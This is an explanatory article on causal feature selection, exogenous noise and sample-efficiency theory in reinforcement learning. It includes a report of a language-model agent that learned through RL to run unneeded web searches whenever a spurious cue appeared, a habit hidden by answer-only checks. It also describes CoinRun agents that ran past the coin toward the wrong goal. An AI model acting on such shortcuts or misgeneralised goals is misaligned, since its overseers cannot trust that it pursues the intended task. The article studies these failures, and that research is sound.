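# Causal features, invariant representations and sample efficiency in reinforcement learning

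## What causal features are and how they could save data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program or a robot, learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. These agents usually need very many trials, and behaviour that works in one setting often fails in a slightly different one. Research that draws on the study of cause and effect attributes both problems partly to the agent's input. A camera image or a long list of sensor readings contains far more information than the task requires, and only some of what it records affects success. An agent that used only that part might learn from less data, and what it learned might still work in other settings.

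Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes (MDPs). *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the return is the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return.

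A real agent usually receives an observation, such as an image of many thousands of pixel values, rather than the state. An encoder turns the observation into a shorter list of features that the policy uses to choose actions. Researchers use "representation" for both the encoder and the features.

### Four features of one task

Suppose a robot arm on a workbench earns more reward the closer its tip is to a target, which moves along a motorised track in front of it. One of the arm's commands also switches on an indicator light, which doesn't affect the reward. A television is playing behind the bench.

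A causal graph of this scene has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. Arrows run from the action to the arm's position and to the light, and from the arm's position and the target's position to the reward. The target's position affects its own next position, and each television picture affects the next, but no arrow runs from the television to anything else. An intervention sets a variable from outside or changes the mechanism that produces it, as when someone changes the channel. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes seeing from doing. Seeing $X$ changes one's belief about $Y$, written $P(y \mid x)$, while setting $X$ may or may not change $Y$ itself, written $P(y \mid do(x))$.

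The two can differ. Suppose that in the training room a single timer moves the target to the left end of the track and starts the evening news. An encoder could learn to treat the news on screen as a sign that the target is on the left, and in that room the sign would always be right. But changing the channel would not move the target. The television picture is a spurious feature, one that predicts reward or the right action in training without causing it, so the link can break elsewhere. Without the timer, the television would be only a distractor, a part of the observation unrelated to the task.

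Features can be sorted by whether the agent's actions can change them and whether they affect present or future reward, in both cases directly or through other features. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) proposed this classification and illustrated it with a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The person can move the curtain, and its position affects reward. Opening it scares off a bird, but this has no effect on reward. The weather affects reward, but the person can't change it. A distant plane is unaffected by the person and has no effect on reward. The robot arm example has features of all four kinds.

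| | Affects reward | Does not affect reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions can change it (controllable)** | Arm position | Indicator light |
| **Actions cannot change it (exogenous)** | Target position | Television picture |

The rule "keep what affects reward" selects the arm and the target, while "keep what actions can change" selects the arm and the light. Papers describe the features selected by either rule as causal, though some use the term only for features that satisfy both, which here means only the arm. A "causal feature" is therefore a feature kept because of its place in the causal graph, and a claim about causal features has to specify which place.

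The controllability rule fails on this task because it would keep the arm's position but discard the target's. There are still two decent reasons to use the rule elsewhere. One is that it needs no reward signal. *CF-JEPA* (2026) learns from recordings without rewards or task labels, splits its features into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, and uses only the controllable part for control. *CF-JEPA* acknowledges that this works for background clutter but fails for things that interfere with the task directly, such as an object that blocks the view.

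The other reason is that some exogenous features change the reward without changing the best action. Let $x$ be the features that remain and $y$ the features that evolve on their own and never influence $x$. If the reward is a sum, $r = r_x(x) + r_y(y)$, then every policy collects the same expected amount from $r_y$, so the best policy for $x$ alone is the best policy overall. Weather in the curtain example can be ignored in this way, because opening the curtain is best however bright the day is. The moving target can't be ignored. With target position $g$ and reward $-|x-g|$, the best arm position is $g$, and no split of the reward removes that dependence. Wang and colleagues give similar warnings about wind for a sailor and traffic lights for a driver.

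Their formal structure allows more than their summary of it suggests. They describe useful information as both controllable and relevant to reward, but the structure lets $x$ hold anything that does not split off, so a faithful fit to the robot task would keep the target in $x$. Critics have mostly responded to the summary. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) objects that the method tends to overlook factors outside the agent's control even where they may influence reward, and *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* argues that all reward-relevant factors matter for the policy. An older method, from *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021), selects by reward alone, splitting the state into a part that fully determines the reward and a part that carries no information about it.

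Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built a toy task for each of the four cells to see which features remain after training. Each observation is a 12-by-12-pixel image with a background that moves predictably and a small corner patch that is either on or off. In the controllable tasks the agent's action toggles the patch, and in the exogenous ones a coin flip sets it at every step. In tasks where the patch is relevant, the agent earns a reward of 1 when its action matches the patch. Pendharkar trained the same encoder with several objectives, then tested whether a linear classifier could tell from the features if the patch was on. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

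An encoder trained to predict reward and its own future features scored 1.00 on both relevant tasks and about 0.51 on both irrelevant ones. An encoder trained to infer which action the agent had taken scored 0.67 on both controllable tasks and 0.52 on both exogenous ones. The results for the reward rule match the table. Those for the controllability rule are in the expected direction, but the 0.67 is an average of three training runs, one of which reached 1.00 while the others stayed near chance. Adding reward labels to only 2% of the steps raised accuracy on the exogenous, relevant patch to 0.77, and labelling 5% raised it to 1.00.

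In the same experiment, an encoder that received the agent's actions and predicted its own next features lost even the controllable, relevant patch, although that patch's next value follows from its present value and the action. Some features may therefore have been lost because of weak training objectives on tiny images, rather than because of the difference between controllable and exogenous features.

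### Why the causes of the causes count

Reward relevance includes indirect effects, as CartPole illustrates. In this standard practice task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a software library of such tasks, lists four observed numbers: cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and the angular velocity of the pole. The agent earns 1 for every step, and the episode ends if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Whether the agent keeps earning reward therefore depends directly on position and angle, but not on either velocity.

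When the cart is in the centre and the pole leans 10 degrees, the pole may be swinging back towards upright or falling fast. The reward is 1 in both cases, but the episode may last hundreds more steps in the first and end almost at once in the second, so the returns can differ greatly. An agent that kept only position and angle could not distinguish the two cases. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from velocity to the next position and another from there to the reward, so velocity is an ancestor of the reward but not a direct cause.

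Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, use this example and prove a general version. They show that keeping only the variables that the reward function depends on, along with all their ancestors in the causal graph, gives a sound state abstraction in every environment of the family. A sound state abstraction is a mapping that treats states as the same when their differences do not matter for the task. The theorem assumes that the hidden state can be identified from each observation, that variables affect one another only from one time step to the next, and that each environment results from an intervention on a single variable. Zizhao Wang (2026), in *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning*, selects the same variables by first finding the reward's direct causes and then tracing their ancestors through the dynamics.

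A feature can be an ancestor of the reward even if the agent cannot control it. If the motor under the target slows as its battery drains, the battery level is relevant to the arm because it helps predict where the target will be. But the rule discards almost nothing in a scene where most things eventually affect most other things, because nearly every feature is then an ancestor of the reward.

### Block MDPs and exogenous noise

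Theorists need an assumption that ties an image to the state behind it before they can prove anything about agents that learn from images. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) introduced the block MDP for this purpose in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*. A block MDP has a finite set of hidden states, a rule $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for moving among them, and a rule $q(x \mid s)$ that generates an observation $x$ from the current hidden state $s$. Its defining condition is that no observation can come from two hidden states. Observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each hidden state, and there is a perfect decoder that maps every observation to its block.

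Lighting or sensor noise may make the same state produce many images, but each image comes from only one state. This assumption fails on the workbench if the arm can hide the target from the camera, since the same image would then fit several target positions. Du and colleagues leave rewards out of their formal definition because they study exploration. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward, too, depends on the observation only through the hidden state, so an agent with a good decoder faces a problem with a few hidden states instead of countless images.

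The television makes trouble for this scheme. Its pictures are not fresh noise at each step, because one picture predicts the next, so the programme has to count as part of the hidden state and the number of hidden states explodes. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, dealt with this by defining the exogenous block MDP. Its hidden state $z$ has two parts, a task part $s$ and an exogenous part $\xi$, which start independently and move independently:

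$$T(z' \mid z,a) = T(s' \mid s,a)\,T_\xi(\xi' \mid \xi).$$

In one example, an agent is on a path beside a pond. The task state $s$ is the agent's position, and the exogenous state $\xi$ covers the ducks, the passers-by and the changing light. The number of full hidden states is the number of task states times the number of exogenous states. The hope is to learn with an amount of data that grows only with the number of task states.

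The displayed formula does not include reward. Efroni and colleagues add in their introduction that the exogenous part does not affect the agent's task, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states this condition separately, describing an exogenous block MDP "with endogenous rewards". An agent can safely discard $\xi$ only if the formula holds and the reward does not depend on $\xi$. On the workbench, the television belongs in $\xi$. The target belongs in $s$ because the reward depends on it, even though it moves on its own. The formula permits this because it does not require every component of $s$ to respond to actions. The room with the timer does not meet the definition, because the target and the television move together there.

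Other authors use "exogenous" without the reward condition. In the inventory problem of *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026), the exogenous state is customer demand, and revenue depends on it. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to background motion and camera movement in robot videos, which an agent can ignore. A feature described as exogenous is therefore one that actions don't affect, but a reader has to check separately whether the agent can ignore it.

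### From fewer features to fewer samples

Zizhao Wang links a large input space to low sample efficiency, and spurious correlations to poor generalisation. In an invented example of the first link, the arm and the target each have 100 possible positions, the light has 2 states and the television shows 1,000 different pictures, which makes 20 million distinct situations. The arm and the target alone make 10,000. The arm and the light make only 200, which shows that the smallest representation can be useless. An agent that treats every situation as new has to try its actions in each one. Du and colleagues note that, without further structure, the amount of data needed unavoidably depends on the number of observed states.

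This arithmetic overstates the benefit of causal selection, though. A neural network generalises across similar images instead of keeping a separate entry for every situation, and it may learn to ignore the television without help. Selection then saves only the data that the network would have needed to learn this. The agent also needs data to find out which features to keep. Formal sample bounds make the possible saving precise, but experiments are needed to show whether much of it remains in practice.

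Causal knowledge can save data even when no feature can be removed. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) points out that when uncontrollable factors make the reward fluctuate, the agent struggles to separate the effect of its own actions from luck. Its estimates of how to improve become noisy, and it needs more samples to tell good policies from bad ones. An agent that knows its actions cannot move a target can keep the target as a feature and stop testing whether its actions affect it.

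Bareinboim and colleagues treat an environment as a collection of autonomous mechanisms, which give rise to relations that stay the same across environments. New wallpaper behind the workbench doesn't affect the motors or the reward, so a policy that uses only the arm and target as inputs should need no relearning. Invariant causal prediction uses data from several environments to find features whose relation to an outcome holds in all of them. A policy built only on causal predictors is robust while the mechanisms it relies on stay fixed, but weaker motors or a reward for avoiding the target would change those mechanisms. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore overstates the case when it describes such a policy as inherently robust to changes of environment.

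### Three different measurements

An agent can "learn from less data" in three senses. It can need fewer interactions to reach a given score in the environment where it trains. It can need fewer interactions in an environment it has never seen, with none needed if the old policy works at once (zero-shot transfer) and a few if a little practice is enough (few-shot transfer). Or it can need fewer training environments before it copes with a new one. Zhang and colleagues care most about the number of training environments. They cite earlier findings that agents trained by standard methods need many thousands of environments before they generalise, and they hope to replace that quantity with requirements on the kinds of environment the agent sees. A method that needs only two training environments could still need millions of interactions in each.

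Doing better on one count can mean doing worse on another. In the room with the timer, a large bright screen may be easier to read than a small target, so an agent that relies on the spurious feature could learn faster there and then fail in the next room. An encoder that compares fifty rooms may use far more interactions in total than one trained in a single room, but need fewer in the fifty-first.

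Published results often address only one of the ways causal features could save data, or none of them. Wang and colleagues compared their Denoised MDP with Dreamer, an agent that learns by reconstructing whole images, on three simulated movement tasks. On the plain tasks, Dreamer did slightly better, with an average return of 849 against 801. When natural videos played in the background, giving Denoised MDP something to filter out, it scored 598 and Dreamer 228. The comparison measured performance within each kind of environment and did not test transfer.

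Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, come closer to testing several things at once. They took a pretrained world model, a learned simulator that an agent uses to plan, and re-encoded its features into four groups that match the cells of the table above. They scored each model on a scale where random actions earn 0 and an expert earns 1. On ten tasks from the training data, the factored model scored 0.199 and the original scored 0.175. On six altered versions of known tasks, with a new background, object or maze layout and no further training, the factored model scored 0.307 and the original scored 0.246. These are zero-shot results at a fixed amount of recorded data, so they don't measure how many interactions factoring could save.

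They also leave some doubt about what the four groups contributed. Jha and colleagues gave a control model the same extra training without the factoring, and neither model was consistently better on individual known tasks. The factored model was clearly better at catching a ball in a cup (0.172 against 0.089), while the control was clearly better in one of the mazes (0.721 against 0.569). The gain on altered versions of familiar tasks did not carry over to four entirely new environments, where neither the factored model nor the original scored meaningfully above random actions. This was a hard test because the environments had their own dynamics and rewards, and the models received only a text description of each task.

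## How agents come to rely on features that do not cause success

Causal selection can help only if agents would otherwise use the wrong features. In the room with the timer, a policy that relies on the television earns the same reward as one that relies on the target, so the reward does not favor either. The agent's policy then depends on which feature its network picks up first, usually the easier one to read. Once the network can choose the right action from the television alone, few errors remain from which it could learn to use the target.

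Imitation learning, in which an agent copies recorded demonstrations instead of collecting reward, has the same weakness. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands next to the cup. The robot can locate the cup by looking at the bowl, and will grasp it successfully until someone moves the bowl.

### A tag that sets off a web search

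In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of error in a language model. They used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set held 500 factual questions, where search is useful, and 500 maths problems, where code is useful. In each run, they added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. The cues were text resembling a web index entry, a "reference" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these cues affects whether a question needs a search. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer, whichever tools it used.

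The trained agent then received each maths problem in two versions, with and without the cue. Since the versions are otherwise identical, any systematic difference in how often the agent searches comes from the cue.

| Cue in training | Search rate on harder maths, with / without cue | Search rate on school maths, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index entry | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
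| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

Agents trained without a cue barely reacted to one in the test, with differences of at most 1.8 percentage points. Reliance on the cue therefore came from the training mix.

Nothing in training discouraged the agent from searching in response to the web-index cue. The cue never appeared on a maths problem during training, and even if it had, an unnecessary search would not have been penalised when the answer was still right. When the cue was added to school maths problems, it raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 84.4% to 83.0%, so anyone who checked only the answers would probably have missed the habit.

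The effect depended on how reliable the cue was. When every question with the answer-tag cue was factual, the cue raised the search rate on harder maths by 21.7 points. When 80% of them were factual, the rise was 11.7 points, and at 70% it was zero. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, but they trained each condition only once and varied the mix for only one cue, so its exact position is unknown.

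They also tried the reverse, adding cues that suggest programming to the maths problems, and found little sign that these cues made the agent run Python on factual questions. Their explanation is that an agent forms a shortcut only to a tool it has learned to use well. Accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. The meaning of the cue also mattered, because programming cues on the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points. The explanation is plausible, but the well-learned and badly learned tasks also differed in subject and tool. A cleaner test would compare the same tool at several levels of skill.

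As a remedy, they had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Searches on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less with or without the cue, and accuracy did not fall. But an agent that had stopped searching entirely would look the same on a maths test. The remedy also requires a judge that can already identify which tool a question needs, and many tasks have no such judge.

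### The white background and the falling book

In the robot experiment of Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, the spurious feature was the colour behind a bookshelf. A robot arm had to pull out a particular book. If the book stood alone, a horizontal pull was enough, but if another book lay on top, the robot had to pull vertically to keep that book from falling. *CUPID* (2025), which first reported the experiment, gives the make-up of the 120 demonstrations:

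| Scene | Background | Correct pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Another book on top | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Another book on top | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

The two motions are equally common overall. But three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background use the horizontal pull, and all those with a dark background use the vertical one. The robot can see the second book, which actually determines the right motion.

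Agia tested the policy against the white background, with small changes in the number and position of the other books on the shelves. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. It often pulled horizontally and brought down the book on top. He then estimated how much each demonstration had helped or harmed the policy's results and removed the most harmful ones, which were mainly horizontal pulls against the white background. A policy trained on the remaining data succeeded in 84% of trials.

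The background is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. All the tests used a white background, so no comparison isolates the effect of colour, although one did isolate the effect of the search cue. Removing horizontal pulls also makes that motion rarer overall, which would help a policy that overused it whatever the background.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, did make such a comparison, using robot policies that take a camera image and a written instruction. They trained each policy on two simulated tasks filmed from different viewpoints, then swapped the viewpoints. After the swap, a policy that relies on the viewpoint instead of the instruction will attempt the wrong task. Several policies did, but SmolVLA never did, although it is much smaller than some that failed. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained vision-and-language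 component with another generally made it worse, even though the demonstrations were the same. How easy a feature is to read therefore depends on the network as well as the scene, so nobody can predict a shortcut from the dataset alone.

### When more input makes a worse driver

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known account of the problem. It describes a network that learns to drive by behavioural cloning, that is, by predicting an expert's action from what the expert saw. The image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light never starts to brake. A second network, trained on images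 without the dashboard, has to rely on cues such as pedestrians instead, and drives well.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the dashboard example on standard benchmark tasks and Atari games. They trained two policies on the same demonstrations, but gave one of them the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, this input appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations not used in training. When the policies chose the actions themselves, the one with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the other policy but played worse.

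The same pattern appeared in another group's experiment in a realistic driving game, which compared a policy that saw the car's recent path with one that did not.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The numbers of interventions and collisions varied a lot between runs, but the direction of the effect was consistent. Driving is smooth, so an expert's next action is usually the same as the last one. A policy that can infer the last action therefore does well on recordings by repeating it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. In a related failure, policies that receive the car's speed learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and then never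 pull away.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy begins with a single policy that can run with any subset of its input features switched off. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, each a guess about what the expert was responding to. The agent then tries some of these in the environment and favours those that earn the most reward, or asks the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. Either way, the agent needs more than the recorded demonstrations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* also objects that the experiments showing this method used simplified environments, with the misleading feature added by hand.

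Researchers still disagree about what to call the problem. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier work denied that causal confusion was involved and blamed covariate shift, in which a policy's own mistakes lead it into situations the expert never recorded. The two accounts are hard to separate because de Haan and colleagues also say that the shift turns a harmless correlation into a crash. More recordings of the same kind are not guaranteed to help under either account. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a controller in which part of the network can match its training target exactly by copying one of its inputs, a shortcut that no amount of data removes.

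### What the demonstrator saw

An agent that learns from its own actions has an advantage over the cloned driver. If it waits for the brake light before braking, it crashes, loses reward and changes its behaviour. Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, express part of this advantage as a precise condition. The learner must be able to carry out the policy that produced the data, which requires it to observe everything that policy used to choose its actions. When this condition holds, ordinary conditional probabilities give the effects of actions, and standard reinforcement learning needs no separate causal model to estimate expected rewards.

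In an earlier version of the paper, *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024), they illustrate the condition with a hockey player. The player is healthy half the time and shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot from close range goes in if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not, and the goalkeeper is unhealthy half the time. A coach who can't tell whether the player is healthy studies recordings of past games. Every recorded shot came from a healthy player, so half of the shots went in:

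$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{close}, \text{shot}) = 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the coach orders a player who is close to the goal to shoot regardless, the player will be injured half the time:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{close}, do(\text{shot})) = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Health is a hidden confounder, an unobserved common cause of the action and the reward. For the player, who knows their own health, the two probabilities are equal. A healthy player who shoots from close range scores half the time, whether the player or the coach chose the shot. In general, if the observations $x$ include every direct cause of the action $a$, then $P(y \mid x, do(a)) = P(y \mid x, a)$, because the choice of action then gives no further information about anything hidden.

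Online learning meets the condition because the agent chooses its exploratory actions based on its own observations, even when it sometimes acts at random. Learning from someone else's data can also meet it. In Go, both players see the whole board, so a program that studies recorded games sees what the players saw. The condition fails when the demonstrator saw more than the learner. In a driving example, the human driver reacts to the tail lights of the car in front, but the learner has only drone footage, which doesn't show those lights no matter how much of it is collected.

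An encoder can therefore introduce confounding by removing a feature that the policy used while collecting the data. Suppose the player's past shots depended on health, and a new encoder drops health from the stored records. The player is then in the same position as the coach when learning from their own data.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that in de Haan and colleagues' brake-light example, the learner sees all of the expert's inputs but doesn't know which of them the expert used. Hidden confounding therefore does not explain why the learner relies on the light. Schulte and Poupart's result concerns the effect of an action on reward, which a cloned policy never estimates. The policy predicts what the expert would do, and the light is an excellent predictor of that. Imitation can thus go wrong in two ways. The demonstrator may have seen more than the learner, and even when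 both saw the same things, the learner gets no reward from which it could discover that it relied on the wrong input. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recordings that includes rewards, but the agent can't try an action to check its estimate.

### Running past the coin

Yet the search-tool agent picked up a spurious cue even though it learned from its own actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gives a simpler example of this problem in online learning. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call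 this goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its abilities but uses them for the wrong goal.

Success rates alone can hide this failure, since an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent trained on 100,000 levels and collected the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

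Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. It gave high values to positions near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The agent had learned to go right rather than to seek the coin, and its critic had learned to value the wall.

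All of this is consistent with Schulte and Poupart. In the training levels, moving right did cause the agent to reach the coin, and the agent estimated that effect correctly. But it had never seen a level with the coin anywhere else, so it had no data on what moving right would achieve there. Similarly, the hockey player has never taken a shot while injured, so the player has no record of how such shots turn out. An online agent can have accurate causal estimates for every situation it has met and still generalise badly to a new one. If it keeps learning after the change, low rewards can lead it to correct its behaviour, but this requires more data.

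A little variety in training can close the gap in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough. But in a maze where the reward was always near one corner, the agent kept relying on the corner until the reward could appear over quite a large area.

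When training does not distinguish between two features, the network's own tendencies determine which one the agent follows. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new kinds of maze. Overall, shape guided these agents' choices more strongly than colour. The difference between the two results is a reason to be cautious about general rules for which features are "easy".

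Brown and Young also trained most of their agents on a second goal after the first. The agents were still drawn to the first goal's features even when those features played no part in the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents relied on it more heavily and learned much less about the second goal's new features. An agent that learns to rely on the wrong feature in one environment may therefore keep relying on it after training in another, especially if the feature still happens to work there.

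## How much data a smaller state can save in theory

An agent that relies on the wrong features usually needs more data to correct itself. Theorists have tried to work out how much data an agent saves by using only the right ones.

Suppose a controller reads 20 sensors, each rounded to one of 10 levels. The sensors can show $10^{20}$ different combinations of readings. If only two sensors matter, the controller has just $10^2 = 100$ combinations to learn about. At a thousand new combinations per second, it would need about three billion years to see all $10^{20}$, but only a tenth of a second to see the 100. In general, $d$ factors with $S$ values each give $S^d$ states, and $k$ relevant factors give $S^k$.

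This count applies to tabular methods, which keep a separate estimate for every state. The number of episodes they need grows polynomially with the number of states. An engineer who knew which two sensors mattered could disconnect the other 18 and get the whole saving. An agent usually has to find the two sensors itself, which also takes data.

### Searching for the factors that matter

Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, studied this search and proposed an algorithm called ExoRL. They assume that the state is a list of $d$ factors and that some unknown set $I$ of at most $k$ factors makes up the task part. Writing $s_I$ for the task part and $s_{-I}$ for the rest, they require

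$$T(s' \mid s,a) = T_{\text{task}}(s'_I \mid s_I,a)\;T_{\text{rest}}(s'_{-I} \mid s_{-I}), \qquad R(s,a) = R_{\text{task}}(s_I,a).$$

The two parts must also start independently. The task part therefore has to include every factor that actions can change and every factor that affects the reward. In the robot arm example, it leaves out only the television.

The factors outside the task part may depend on one another in any way. For example, every pixel of a television picture may depend on all the pixels of the previous one. Older algorithms that assume each variable depends directly on only a few others therefore don't apply.

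As a crude search, the agent can run a standard tabular learner separately on every set of at most $k$ factors, measure how well each resulting policy performs, and keep the best. With 20 sensors and $k=2$, there are 190 pairs with 100 states each, or 19,000 states in total, compared with $10^{20}$ for all the sensors together. But the number of sets grows roughly as $d^k$. With 100 factors and $k=5$, there are about 75 million sets of five.

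Efroni and colleagues explain why it can fail to test the factors first, by trying different actions and discarding every sensor that doesn't respond. An effect may be so weak that detecting it takes a huge number of trials. It may also appear only in a state that takes planning to reach. For example, a valve may work only after the agent has opened two others in the right order. The agent then has to explore before it can test, but it can't explore efficiently until it knows which factors matter. Exploration can also create misleading correlations. If the agent happens to move the arm left whenever the news is on, the arm's position and the television become correlated in its data, although neither affects the other.

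ExoRL avoids having to classify every factor. It looks for a policy cover, a small collection of policies such that, for each state of the task part, one of them reaches that state almost as often as any policy could. For a task with a single move, and with all probabilities known, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For every set of at most $k$ factors and every combination of their values, it computes the highest probability of reaching that combination with a policy that may look at any $k$ factors.
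2. It finds the smallest set of factors such that policies looking only at that set achieve all of these probabilities.
3. This leaves far too many policies, on the order of $d^k$, so it selects one small set of factors whose policies also cover the combinations for all the other sets. At most $S^k$ policies remain.

Step 2 excludes the television because watching it can't help the agent move the arm. An agent that ignores the television reaches every combination just as reliably, so the smallest set never includes it. The exploration policies can also ignore the target, since the arm can reach any position without reference to it. The target becomes useful later, when the algorithm uses the cover to gather data about rewards and improve its final policy.

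For longer tasks, ExoRL builds a cover for each time step in turn. It works backwards from that step, using the covers already built for earlier ones. In practice it must estimate the probabilities from trial runs, so an irrelevant factor can look slightly helpful by chance. The algorithm therefore adds a penalty for each extra factor, large enough to outweigh the estimation error.

### What the bound amounts to

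With probability at least $1-\delta$, ExoRL returns a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Up to a constant, the number of episodes it needs is at most

$$k^3 A H^2 M^3\,(M+H^2)\,L\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\eta^2}\right),$$

where $M=S^k$ is the largest possible number of task states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $L=\log(dSAH/\delta)$. The total number of factors, $d$, appears only inside the logarithm. With 4 actions, 10 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, going from 20 sensors to 20,000 multiplies the bound by only about 1.6.

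The quantity $\eta$ measures reachability. At each time step, every state of the task part must either be impossible to reach or be reachable by some policy with probability at least $\eta$. Rare states increase the amount of data needed. If reaching a state takes 20 moves in a row that each succeed half the time, $\eta$ is about one in a million and $1/\eta^2$ is about $10^{12}$. The user must also supply a lower limit for $\eta$ and an upper limit for $k$. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm could work without $\eta$.

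The formula is a poor guide to how many episodes a real problem would take. For the 20 sensors, with 4 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon = \eta = 0.1$, it gives about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ episodes. The crude search appears to need far fewer. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* quotes a standard guarantee for tabular learners, which implies roughly $H^4NA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a problem with $N$ states. That is 400 million episodes for each pair of sensors and fewer than $10^{11}$ for all the sets together. On these figures, which leave out constants, ExoRL needs fewer episodes than the crude search only once there are a few thousand sensors.

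Both figures are upper limits from proofs, and either algorithm might need far less data. The theorem shows that a huge number of irrelevant factors adds almost nothing to the data an agent needs, even when its actions have random results. The same is not true of computing time, because ExoRL still goes through every set of at most $k$ factors.

### From sensor readings to images

ExoRL receives a list of factors, each with a few possible values. Camera images don't come with such a list, because the position of the arm is spread over many pixels. Efroni, Misra and colleagues had already given an algorithm for images when they defined the exogenous block MDP. It trains its encoder by inferring the agent's past actions, and the data it needs grows with the number of task states and the logarithm of the number of candidate encoders. But the task part must respond almost deterministically to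 actions and return to the same starting state after every episode, so that the agent can repeat a sequence of actions to get another image of the same hidden state.

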